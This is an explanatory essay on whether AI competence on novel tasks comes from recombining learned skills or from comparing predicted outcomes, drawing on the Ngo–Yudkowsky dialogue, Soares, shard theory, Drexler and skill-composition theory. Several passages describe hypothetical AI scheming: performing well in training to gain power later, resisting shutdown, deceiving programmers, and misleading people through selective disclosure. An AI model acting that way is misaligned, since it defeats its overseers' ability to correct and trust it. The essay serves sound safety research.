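# Recombining learned skills as a route to competence on novel tasks

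## What the question is and which terms it needs

An artificial intelligence system has general competence to the extent that it succeeds at tasks its makers never trained it on. There are two main accounts of how a system could do this. On one account, it combines skills it already has in a new way. On the other, it predicts the consequences of several possible actions and takes the one whose consequences best serve a goal. Psychologists make a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed actions in animals. The distinction matters to writers on AI safety because many of their worries concern systems that predict consequences. The two accounts are compatible, and much of the disagreement is over how much a system can do by combining skills before it has to predict consequences.

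### One task, three methods

A cook is making stuffed chicken breast for guests for the first time when the oven fails, an hour before they arrive. The recipe calls for 25 minutes in a hot oven. A cook who can only follow stored recipes is stuck, because the recipe gives no other way to cook the chicken.

A more practised cook might make dinner without much thought. With raw meat and a hot pan, the cook browns the meat, as for a steak. When the outside is brown but the middle is still raw, the cook lowers the flame and puts on a lid, as for a stew. When the meat is cooked, the cook rests it on a warm plate, as for a roast. Nobody taught the cook this sequence for this dish. Each step leaves the food in a state that prompts the next, and the cook never pictures the finished dinner or compares it with another.

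Or the cook could stop and compare the options. Poaching would make the filling leak. Thin slices would fry quickly but leave nothing to stuff. A neighbour has a working oven but may be out. Browning the meat and then covering the pan should give a hot, safe meal by eight. The cook then reaches for the pan, and may make exactly the same movements as the practised cook, who didn't compare anything.

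A skill is a reusable ability to carry out one kind of step, such as browning meat, inserting an item in a list or applying a lemma in a proof. Recombination, or composition, means using known skills together, in sequence or in a branching structure, to do a task. A heuristic is a learned rule that links a kind of situation to a response without comparing outcomes. Heuristics can work very well. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a bond trader whose rules of thumb beat explicit reasoning about every trade, though the same rules might fail in another market.

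Search means generating several alternatives and comparing them before committing to one. A world model is information in a system that lets one predict how actions will affect its environment, such as the cook's expectation that poaching would make the filling leak. Consequentialist reasoning uses such predictions to choose actions, ranking the predicted outcomes by a goal. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI safety, describes it as doing X because one forecasts that X leads to a preferred outcome Y. The term does not refer to consequentialism, the moral theory.

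The deliberating cook also recombined known skills. Recombination describes what a solution is made of, while consequentialist reasoning describes how it was chosen, so evidence of recombination doesn't show whether any comparison of outcomes took place. Search can also happen without consequentialist reasoning. A cook who leafs through a book for the recipe most like the failed one is searching, but is comparing recipes by resemblance rather than by outcome. A cook may also know what a lid does and never use that knowledge.

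Some writers use "consequentialist" more widely. In a 2021 written dialogue between the AI researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky counted a whole cat as a "baby consequentialist" because it ends up with the mouse even when its surroundings vary. He granted that much of the cat's behaviour may consist of looked-up patterns, tuned towards catching mice by past success and failure, with no obvious search at the moment of action. Arbital has a separate word, "pseudoconsequentialist", for systems that act as if they were pursuing results but do not forecast them. The distinction is worth keeping because, if every system that reliably reaches an end were a consequentialist, competent systems would be consequentialists almost by definition, and calling them that would not show whether they make forecasts.

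A habit and a calculation can produce the same movements, so animal researchers tell them apart by changing the value of the reward. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink. The final stage of training lasted two days for one group and seven for the other, overtrained group. The mice were tested on two days, once after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour they had been earning and once after the same time with another flavour. In each test they had ten minutes with the lever and no rewards. The briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, while the overtrained mice pressed about as much after either flavour. When each press delayed the drink, the overtrained mice pressed more than the others and earned less.

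*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that goal-directed actions look like habits in this test when the procedure fails to devalue the outcome properly. An animal that still wants the drink has good reason to keep pressing.

### Training and distribution

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes, and training as the process that updates them step by step to improve performance. A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text, and developers usually train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate given examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system makes its own attempts, a program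 or a person scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. RL post-training is reinforcement learning applied to a language model. When the model works as an agent, taking actions over many steps, a surrounding program called a harness controls what input each call to the model receives and what happens to the output.

Reinforcement learning selects behaviour by its results, but the trained system need not predict results itself. Arbital gives the example of a system that learns to play Pong, the early video game of bat and ball. The system may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves and just repeat what won before. As long as the game stays the same, its moves look as if they were chosen in order to win.

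A system's training distribution is the range of cases it meets in training and how often each occurs. Cases like these are in distribution, and all others are out of distribution. Compositional generalization is success on combinations of known parts that were absent from training. Systematic generalization is the strong form of this, in which a system that can handle some combinations of the parts can handle every well-formed one. Length generalization is success on tasks with more steps or longer inputs than those in training.

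### Kinds of novelty

A task can be new because it needs a new combination of known skills. He, Li and colleagues (2026) study this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using simple operations on stored data. In the list 1, 2, 3, with positions counted from zero, inserting 4 at position 2 gives 1, 2, 4, 3. This uses one skill once. A composed task uses several operations, each applied to the result of the previous one. For example, deleting the item at position 0 from the new list and then inserting 5 at position 1 gives 2, 5, 4, 3.

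He and colleagues draw such a task as a dependency graph, with a node for each use of a skill and an arrow wherever one result feeds into another. The graph may be a chain that repeats a single skill, or a chain of different skills, which also requires the model to switch between them. Or it may branch and merge, as when a cook prepares sauce and meat separately and then combines them. At a merge, the model has to retrieve results from well before the latest step.

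Longer chains are a separate difficulty, even when every step is familiar. A cook who can make dinner for four may fail with forty, because an early mistake spoils whatever comes after it. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of mathematics tests, includes a related kind of problem, called exploratory, in which a model trains on counting the rectangles inside an octagon and then has to count those inside a twelve-sided figure. In its compositional problems, by contrast, a model that has separately practised finding common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

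Sometimes a novel task requires a skill that was never learned. A cook who can brown and cover food but has never held a boning knife can't bone a fish by combining those two skills. He et al. include tests of this kind, in which models trained on other data structures are given tasks that require computation in several dimensions.

The remaining kind of novelty, which Sun and colleagues call transformative, is the need for a new strategy. In one of their examples, the training task is to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, and the natural method is to go through the cases one by one. The test task is to count the words of length n that can be formed from three letters, each available n − 1 times. Going through the cases is impractical for large n. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that consist of one letter repeated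 n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

Yet counting all the words and subtracting a few are familiar skills. Described at that level, the new strategy is a new combination of those skills, and the new step was seeing that the combination applied. Similarly, a skill that seems to be missing can be redescribed as a combination if the system can build it from smaller skills. How we classify a task therefore depends on how finely we divide skills. A researcher who reports that a model failed because it lacked a skill, or succeeded by combining skills, needs some independent evidence of which skills the model had.

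### How a system chooses, and how far its goals reach

Discussions of capable AI often conflate two questions. The first is whether the system compares predicted outcomes before it acts. The second is whether one set of goals governs what it does in every context. A system can have both properties, only one, or neither.

| | One set of goals in every context | No such set |
|---|---|---|
| Compares predicted outcomes | An imagined paperclip maximizer | A chess engine with search |
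| Does not compare them | Natural selection | A chess network's policy without search |

Arbital counts a chess program that searches far ahead as a consequentialist within a narrow domain. The program predicts replies and ranks the positions they lead to, but it predicts only what happens on the board. A human player can also predict that the move will win the game, that winning the game will win the tournament, and that the prize money will pay for a hired car to fetch milk. Ngo, in the dialogue with Yudkowsky, imagined a less narrow planner that also predicts and compares outcomes. It takes a situation and a goal as input and returns a plan, so its goal changes with the request.

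A chess program that plays without search is still competent only at chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy network, the part that turns a position directly into preferences among moves. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, using a single pass through that network for each move and without exploring replies.

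A program that plays without search may still compare moves, though. The largest networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the chess site Lichess, also without explicit search during play. They were trained on evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional engine, to estimate the value of each legal move, and a program that plays the highest-valued move is ranking predicted outcomes. A network might also look ahead within a single pass, which only an examination of its internals could reveal. BT4 belongs in the bottom row of the table only on the assumption that it does not look ahead in this way.

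Unlike the others, natural selection is a process without a mind. It applies a single criterion, reproduction, to every organism in every habitat, and it does not forecast. As an example, Arbital points out that human DNA did not adjust at once when people began to use birth control.

The paperclip maximizer, a standard thought experiment, judges every policy, including improving its own abilities, by how many paperclips would result. It is a unified consequentialist, meaning that in every context it decides what to do by consequentialist reasoning in pursuit of one set of goals.

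Real systems may not fit neatly into any one cell. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The agent might have a habit of going for keys whenever it sees one, or it might be comparing outcomes while mistakenly believing that it might need the key. The behaviour alone is not enough to tell which.

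### Why the answer matters

Some of the gravest predictions about advanced AI concern systems that weigh long-run outcomes, including those of deceiving the people who build them. Arbital attributes strategies such as resisting shutdown and deceiving the programmers to some degree of consequentialism combined with some grasp of the relevant domains. If novel tasks require consequentialist reasoning, as some who make these predictions hold, developers who train for general competence will also produce that reasoning. If recombining learned skills can account for most of that competence, competence alone is weaker evidence that a system reasons this way. The predictions also require goals that extend beyond the task at hand, since a system might compare outcomes only within that task, as the chess engine does.

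*Scheming AIs* is about the case where both conditions hold. It defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The model's good behaviour must depend on a calculation that behaving well is to its advantage, and it must be ready to stop when the calculation changes. An assistant that answers short requests helpfully might get much of its reward through local heuristics, without any such calculation. Carlsmith therefore suggests that scheming may demand more goal-directedness than the training tasks do. But he does not treat a tangle of heuristics and impulses as safe, since humans are partly such a tangle and still deceive one another and seek power.

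## The argument that novel tasks require consequentialist reasoning, and the replies

Some writers who expect advanced AI to be dangerous think that learned skills, however a system combines them, will fail on the hardest tasks. They expect successful systems to choose actions by predicting their outcomes, and to pursue the same goals in every situation. None of these writers sets out the whole argument in one place, so the four steps below are a reconstruction.

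1. Hard tasks contain situations that no stock of learned responses covers.
2. To succeed in those situations, a system has to select its actions by their predicted outcomes.
3. Training produces this ability as one general faculty, rather than as many local ones.
4. The faculty comes to serve one set of goals in every context.

Most of the material comes from the 2021 dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Gillen and Barnett's 2024 report *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. Yudkowsky asked readers of the dialogue not to call any of his replies his main argument, since he was answering Ngo's specific questions. He was predicting which systems current training methods would produce first,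 not claiming that every possible mind must work this way. Gillen and Barnett likewise think that safely constrained powerful AI is possible but unlikely to come from current methods.

Someone might accept only part of the argument, agreeing that curing cancer requires a system that predicts outcomes but still expecting that system to work on whatever goal its user gives it.

### Situations that learned responses do not cover

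Gillen and Barnett have in mind projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. Such a project could be attempted in an enormous number of ways, very few of which would succeed. People can describe the result they want, but nobody knows the steps to reach it. The work also requires many different skills, including some that don't exist yet. During the Manhattan Project, scientists invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate integrals that are too complicated to calculate directly.

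Gillen and Barnett argue that a system couldn't prepare all its responses in advance. Each response must be computed, and the possible obstacles far outnumber the ones any project will meet, so dealing with obstacles as they arise takes less computation. They add that a system with only prepared responses couldn't handle a new class of obstacle.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about bureaucracies. When people don't trust an official to pursue a goal honestly, they write rules for the official to follow. To work as well as a competent person who had the goal, the rules would have to cover every circumstance, and there would be too many to write down. Soares has used chess to make the point. A player can't list all their moves at the start of a game because there are too many possible replies, so they have to keep thinking as the game goes on.

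These arguments work well against a system that stores one response for each situation, but a system that recombines skills stores only the skills. With 50 skills, it can form 50¹⁰ different ten-step sequences, about a hundred million billion. It doesn't have to choose the sequence in advance, because the result of each step can prompt the next, as it did for the practised cook. It does need something to trigger the right skill in a state it has never encountered. Whether learned triggers can do that reliably is an empirical question that counting the possible situations can't settle.

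Skills that don't exist yet are a harder case for recombination, but Gillen and Barnett's own examples show people building new skills out of old ones. Newton and Leibniz connected integration with differentiation in the 17th century, but a rigorous definition of the integral required the mathematics of limits, and Riemann gave one in the 19th century. Riemann already knew the parts of the definition, but generations of mathematicians had worked to produce them. A system that has to do comparable work within one project must be able to add to its own stock of skills.

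Yudkowsky conceded that a "shallow mind" might be able to prove the ABC conjecture, a famous statement in number theory whose proof is in dispute. If a machine-readable proof could save humanity, he said, one might try to build a system that learned a huge number of fairly shallow proof patterns by practising against itself. It would never understand mathematics as deeply as people do, but its wide memory and deep search might be enough. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out. AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026, and if those systems work in the way he described, his concession may cover a good deal of what AI has achieved since he made it.

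Yudkowsky still thought that mathematics involves pursuing goals. Human mathematicians set out to prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and he thought even a pattern-based prover would need an outer program to direct its search, as in AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing itself. But he thought the outer program might not need to reason about itself, and that a superhuman prover of this sort could plausibly lack agency.

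Yudkowsky was far less hopeful about engineering. Ngo asked how designing molecular machines differs from predicting how proteins fold, which the AI system AlphaFold 2 already did well. Yudkowsky answered that memorized shallow patterns might "overlap and recombine into larger cognitive structures" that could do the design work without ever learning about humans. He called this one of the more plausible miracles one could name in advance, but he did not expect it. Even then, he said, the result would be a consequentialist that considers only its own engineering problem. He was treating recombination as one way consequentialist reasoning might arise.

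In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that there is a sharp line between heuristics and the reasoning Yudkowsky had in mind. Shah agreed that plans with a large effect on the world require consequentialist reasoning, but he expected heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they produced such plans. He thought Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change. If Shah is right, there may be no level of difficulty at which learned responses stop working and a different process replaces them.

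### Choosing by predicted outcome

Soares wrote his post for people who were reassured that language models didn't seem to want much. He observed that AI systems in 2023 were poor at long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, and that they showed little behaviour that looked like wanting. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. Long projects keep running into obstacles, so the systems that finish them will be those that keep returning to their original target instead of drifting to a new one at each obstacle.

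He called this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would normally say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the book's third chapter as making a similar point, that AI has no desires of its own but we can reason about it as though it did.

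This definition makes Soares's claim easier to defend but less informative about how a system chooses. Yudkowsky's cat also wants the mouse in this sense, whether or not it predicts anything. So even if Soares is right about long projects, the systems that complete them might not predict outcomes. Gillen and Barnett also limit their claim to behaviour, and expect such a system to be messy inside. But they go beyond behaviour when they argue that a system that stores the outcome it wants can study an unforeseen obstacle and work out a way past it. This argument supports the need for prediction only if no combination of learned responses would have got past the obstacle.

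A mathematical theorem shows that agents which reliably reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. We can therefore infer something about an agent's mechanism from its behaviour, but an agent could have a world model without using it to choose its actions.

Yudkowsky gave a more specific reason to expect prediction in science. A scientist designing an experiment looks for a set-up whose result would differ depending on which hypothesis is true, and finding one requires working out what each hypothesis predicts. This is probably the strongest argument that some tasks require comparing outcomes. It doesn't cover all experiments, since a laboratory can learn a lot from familiar designs, such as changing one thing and comparing the result with an untreated sample.

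Ngo argued that intelligence is possible without much agency, by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. He expected that a system trained mainly on prediction would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. He offered GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence, because it could do various reasoning tasks but was not very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 worked through a great many memorized shallow patterns, and said this was why he doubted that larger versions would reach general intelligence.

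Ngo also raised the case of a poet who writes line by line. The poet may look only a few words ahead and consider only a couple of options, yet finish with a highly polished poem. Ngo asked whether this counts as a search through possible poems. Yudkowsky answered that the danger comes from how strong and effective the search is, rather than from the details of the planning. He said that asking for a planning system that isn't consequentialist is like asking for "nonwet water". Because a plan is a path to an outcome, he counted producing one as consequentialist even if a malfunctioning time machine did it without any thought. This is again his wider sense of "consequentialist", which leaves open whether any particular planner predicts and compares outcomes.

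### Saying what achieves a goal, and wanting it

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that a system could be good at saying which action would produce the most X without wanting X. One test is to ask the same system which action would produce the most Y. If it answers just as well, it may simply be good at predicting the consequences of actions, with the user deciding what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Christiano thought that arguments for AI risk depend on people being unable to control what a system wants, and that Soares's definition blurred the difference between systems whose wants people can control and systems whose wants they can't.

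According to this reply, the system may compare outcomes but need not have goals of its own. The reply is therefore relevant mainly to whether one set of goals comes to govern everything a system does.

Soares's defenders answered that a long project can't be done by asking the system for a plan once. A biologist can't write down in advance what to do after every possible result, because some results will change how the biologist thinks about the problem, so something has to keep reasoning as results come in. Others replied that one could ask the system for a good next action at each step. One commenter imagined a six-month project in which a person looks at each hour of the AI's work and rates how promising it seems. Training on such ratings might produce a system that wants to take actions that look good to the rater but never comes to want the result of the project.

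The most persuasive rejoinder is that a system can pursue a goal even if the language model in it does not. Suppose a program repeatedly prompts a model for the next step towards Y, carries out the answer and reports the result back. Together, the program and the model pursue Y and find ways round obstacles as they go. As projects get harder, developers have a reason to let the combined system deal with more obstacles by itself. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in the 2021 dialogue, saying that a planner that only writes its plans down is "one line of outer shell command away" from a system that carries them out.

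The rejoinder shows that an indifferent model can be part of a dangerous machine, but not that the machine is a unified consequentialist, because someone can still edit the line of the program that names Y.

### One general faculty

Yudkowsky expects abilities to come in bundles. As an example, he said that nobody could build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones merely because it has never practised on them, since whatever training produces for red cars will be close to what blue cars need. He thought that proving theorems, chipping flint handaxes and manipulating people have more in common than they seem to, and that people who don't know what they have in common will overestimate how easily a system could have one without the others.

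Yudkowsky's main evidence was human history. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for skills like making handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains later built nuclear power plants, which natural selection had never selected for. Humans have a visual cortex but no part of the brain devoted to designing cars. He also argued that training might favour general abilities because a difficult problem contains many subproblems, and a search for solutions will usually find patterns that help with all of them before it finds a separate solution for each.

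Ngo pointed to a difference between human evolution and the training of neural networks. A person's genes can't carry everything the parents learned, so every child has to learn about the world again. This bottleneck made evolution favor the ability to learn new things, and Ngo thought that people would otherwise be much worse at novel tasks. A network keeps what it learns in its weights, so its training favors that ability less strongly. Yudkowsky agreed about the effect on humans. He also granted that a system might be slower to extend its abilities from theorem-proving to taking over the world if it lacked such a bottleneck and kept its search separate from its memorized patterns.

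Ngo said people are also biased in the other direction, because they tend to treat various human abilities as one thing when they don't know how those abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears and the parts of the brain that serve them. That person would be more inclined to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. So ignorance can make abilities look either more or less separate than they are, and we can't tell from the human case which mistake we are making about AI.

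Training might also limit how long a system can pursue something. Ngo imagined an agent that had practised experiments lasting hours or days but couldn't keep track of things when left running for a month, because it had never learned to do so for that long. Yudkowsky recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had handled inputs about ten times as long as those in its training. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, but would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

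Limits on computation can also support either side. Gillen and Barnett argue for one method that handles each obstacle as it arises, because preparing for all of them would take too much computation. A critic of a related argument pointed out that comparing outcomes takes much more computation than running a heuristic. Training that rewards speed or low computation may therefore preserve heuristics where they work well enough. A system that uses heuristics for familiar obstacles and compares outcomes only for strange ones would not have to prepare for every obstacle or compare outcomes every time, and people seem to work this way.

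### One set of goals

The 2021 dialogue and the two later texts offer the least support for the last step. Yudkowsky said that a system pushed to do difficult things must get the parts of its thinking to work together ("stop stepping on your own feet"), and that this process can end in only one place. Soares holds that systems which succeed at long projects must pursue some targets robustly, but he expects "a tangled web of correlates" rather than the exact goal their makers intended. He compares them with humans, who evolved wants that helped them reproduce and then invented birth control. Gillen and Barnett allow for constraints as well as goals, such as a rule against killing, but they think a system looking hard for ways to reach an outcome will tend to find loopholes in simple rules. For example, it might obey a ban on false statements but still mislead people by choosing which facts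 to reveal.

None of this requires a system to have a single set of goals that governs everything it does. Soares expects his system to treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle, but a system could do that within one project without having lasting aims outside it. In a review of Soares's post, Steven Byrnes noted that a system might also want to act with integrity, and that this desire might outweigh the goal it is pursuing when the two conflict, as it can in people.

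Shard theory explains the development of goals differently. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner describe human values as "shards", influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the thought of telling a joke. After enough repetitions, the person has a friendship shard, which affects decisions when friends are involved. *Shard Theory* extends the idea to artificial neural networks, where shards would be computations that steer behaviour and become more likely to run again after leading to reward.

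Shards can be more complex than simple reflexes. In a sketch of the theory by Thane Ruthenis, a child begins by grabbing any lollipop in sight. Later, the same shard can respond to the thought of a lollipop in the next room and favour a plan to get it. Later still, it might favour a well-paid career because the salary would buy more lollipops. The shard then uses predicted outcomes, but it competes with other shards, such as one for avoiding dentists. A mind like this could predict well without having a single set of goals.

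Ruthenis thinks that it would not stay that way, partly because of how training works. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* discusses minds in which every ability serves one fixed goal. Training makes small changes, each of which improves performance by the trainer's measure. As long as the system sometimes passes up a chance to do better by that measure, Ruthenis argues, some change would make it take the chance. Together, these changes would produce a drive to do as well as possible by that measure at the expense of everything else. He accepts that shards are a real stage on the way.

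His other reason is that reflection turns learned habits into goals. Suppose someone has learned to be on guard when they hear crunching in a forest at night. On reflection, they see that this helps them avoid being surprised by a predator, and that avoiding predators helps them avoid death. The wider goal is more useful than the habit because it also applies where there is no crunching to hear, and the person can derive new habits from it. Other habits yield goals such as making loved ones happy and gathering resources for the tribe. Further reflection combines these into something like human prosperity and, he argues, eventually combines all the person's goals into one global goal. In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis follows a simple model agent through this process as it develops from a bundle of heuristics into a superintelligent optimizer.

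The early stages of this story are plausible. People find reasons behind their habits and then act on those reasons. They also change their behaviour quickly after hearing an argument, which would be odd if old shards always prevailed. The later stages are much less certain. Ruthenis points out that a person with a strong fear of spiders could treat it as an unwanted instinct or as a genuine value, and reflection doesn't determine which. He also admits that other impulses sometimes override people's plans, and that sometimes people don't plan at all. Critics replied that human goals often change and that people often welcome this, whereas a mind built around one goal would try to prevent it. One commenter compared many human wants to an apple pie business that starts up when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without struggling to survive.

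The argument from training also has a gap, because training can correct only what the system does during training. If a better behaviour never occurs there, training can't reinforce it, and a patchwork of heuristics that already scores well may persist. The argument from reflection requires a system that reflects on its habits and keeps the results. A language model that begins each task with the same weights and no notes loses those results after each task unless further training or the surrounding program preserves them.

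### Drexler's alternative

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether advanced AI has to be a single agent. He developed the idea in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and in a 2019 report with the same main title, which describes what he calls comprehensive AI services. As *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarizes the model, superintelligence might consist of many narrow systems for particular tasks, though some pressures may still push developers towards systems that act as agents and seek power.

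Drexler returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which he revised in January 2026 and renamed *The Resource Frame*. He argues that we expect intelligent things to look after themselves because every intelligence we knew had evolved. Animals that failed to survive left no descendants, so survival shaped all their abilities. AI developers keep the weights and designs that do well on tasks, and don't test for a system's own survival. He thinks this produces "responsive agency" by default, meaning that the system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, citing Drexler in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly distinguishes the fixed drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, context-dependent goals of digital systems.

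Drexler accepts that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways. Language models learn from text by people who want to live and to have power, and the models can reproduce these patterns. But he thinks developers can alter such patterns more easily than a drive that organizes the whole system. For very large projects, he proposes a division of labour like that in human organizations, using models of any level of intelligence. Some models draw up alternative plans and others assess them. People decide, then other models carry out limited tasks and still others monitor the results.

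Drexler adds that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they need to show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he needs only one workable design that doesn't. This is a good reply to the claim that capable systems must be unified consequentialists, but Yudkowsky did not make that claim. He said that very little is necessarily true of all possible designs and that the first systems to succeed will probably be of the dangerous kind. Drexler's arrangement answers him only if developers will choose it even when it is slower than letting one agent run the whole project. Gillen and Barnett predict that it would be at a serious disadvantage, because people who direct an AI's work would have to understand problems that the AI understands better.

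### Observations that would bear on the argument

Ngo complained that he couldn't tell whether "consequentialism", as Yudkowsky used the word, was a precise concept or just an evocative one. To find out, he asked for predictions made in advance, in an exchange reproduced with the discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test because he saw the idea as more like probability theory than like Newton's theory of gravity, and nobody expects to discover a planet using probability theory alone. He said we can instead ask how we know that actual systems come close to the abstraction. Answering that requires different observations for different steps.

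The most direct evidence on whether learned responses run out comes from tasks that combine practised skills in a way the system has not practised. Ngo and Yudkowsky more or less agreed that one could test whether a system is shallow by giving it an example slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. Yudkowsky would have liked to say that a shallow model might learn 27 × 18 and still not know the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, but he admitted that Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, had already shown the two to be close together. Soares proposed the much harder test of training a model only on data from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it arrives at ideas that people had later. If a system passed using only familiar steps, recombination would work on tasks more novel than the argument allows.

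Researchers can test whether a system selects its actions by predicted outcome. They can change the value of an outcome without further training, as they did with the mice, and see whether the system's behaviour changes at once. In a neural network, they can also look for information about future states and alter it. If the network then switches to the action that would be best if the altered prediction were true, it was using the prediction. The task did not require such information if the network succeeds just as well without any of it.

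The claim that planning relies on one general faculty predicts that practice at planning in one field will help in fields that have little in common with it, and that the same parts of a network will carry out the planning in both. If training in mathematics improved a model's mathematics but not its planning of experiments, Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars would look less apt. An improvement in both would not prove the claim, because the two fields might share some smaller skill, such as checking one's work.

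Christiano's question about X and Y is a good starting point for asking whether a system's goals are unified. If a new prompt changes what the system pursues, and nothing of the old goal remains, then its ability to plan isn't tied to any one goal. Sacrificing its present task for an aim that it also served in unrelated tasks, or trying to stop people from changing that aim, would suggest a unified goal. Observers would need to examine the model and the surrounding program separately, since either could contain a fixed goal.

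This disagreement is hard to turn into a bet. In the discussion of Soares's post, one critic gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers liked at least as often as a novel picked at random from an American bookshop. The critic was 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, a system about as "tool-like" as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could do it. Another commenter objected that the whole disagreement was about what "tool-like" means, and that nobody knew how to measure it. The critic suggested asking AI researchers to rate how much the system seemed to want things.

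## What mathematical results say about combining skills and about world models

Even a modest number of skills can be combined in many ways. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five skills from 100, and each set of five can be ordered in 120 ways. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five skills from 10,000, far more than the number of words in any training set. A model that can handle most of these combinations must therefore handle many that were not in its training data.

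### How training could teach unseen combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that language models become competent at unseen combinations as a by-product of getting better at predicting text. They start from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experimental results. A scaling law relates a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, to its size and the amount of text it trained on. One such law is

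L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The first term reflects the unpredictability of language itself. People can continue a sentence in many ways, so even a perfect model would have this much loss. The other two terms are avoidable loss, and they roughly halve when N and D both grow tenfold.

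Arora and Goyal treat the avoidable loss as a measure of what the model misunderstands. They use an old example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know that "they" means the councilmen. A model that assigns the two readings equal probability will lose points when asked who feared violence, and will often predict the surrounding text badly too.

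The theory also assumes that understanding any passage requires a fixed number of skills, k, drawn at random from the whole stock. A passage with an ambiguous pronoun might therefore also require knowledge of permits, or of almost anything else. Another assumption is that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a passage, and that its errors on them closely follow its avoidable loss. The theory defines the model's competence at a skill as its success rate on passages that require that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills as its success rate on passages that require all of them.

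A low overall error rate doesn't guarantee competence at most skills, because the errors might be concentrated on certain skills. But each passage the model gets wrong requires k random skills, which limits this concentration. Arora and Goyal use the mathematics of random graphs to calculate a limit that holds for any set of errors. This gives guarantees such as "at least 80 per cent of skills have at most 16 per cent of their passages among the errors".

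Dividing the avoidable loss by n gives combinations of n skills the guarantee that single skills had before. For example, suppose a small model fails on 10 per cent of passages and a larger one, with half the avoidable loss, fails on 5 per cent. If we join the passages at random into pairs, and count a pair as a failure when the model fails on either half, the larger model fails on at most 10 per cent of the pairs. Each pair of passages requires 2k random skills, which we can regard as k random pairs of skills. The guarantee that held for the small model and single skills therefore holds for the larger model and pairs of skills.

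If each tenfold increase in scale halves the avoidable loss, the guarantee extends to pairs of skills after a tenfold increase, sets of four after a hundredfold increase, and sets of eight after a thousandfold increase. Arora and Goyal imagine a language with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at most combinations of eight. There are about 10³² ways to pick eight skills in order, so the training text can't have contained most of them.

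This argument relies heavily on the scaling laws, which describe loss on text that the model did not train on. If most of that text uses new combinations of skills, a model that predicts it well must be able to handle new combinations. The theory works out what follows from this success but doesn't explain how a network achieves it. Arora and Goyal say they left out the mechanism on purpose.

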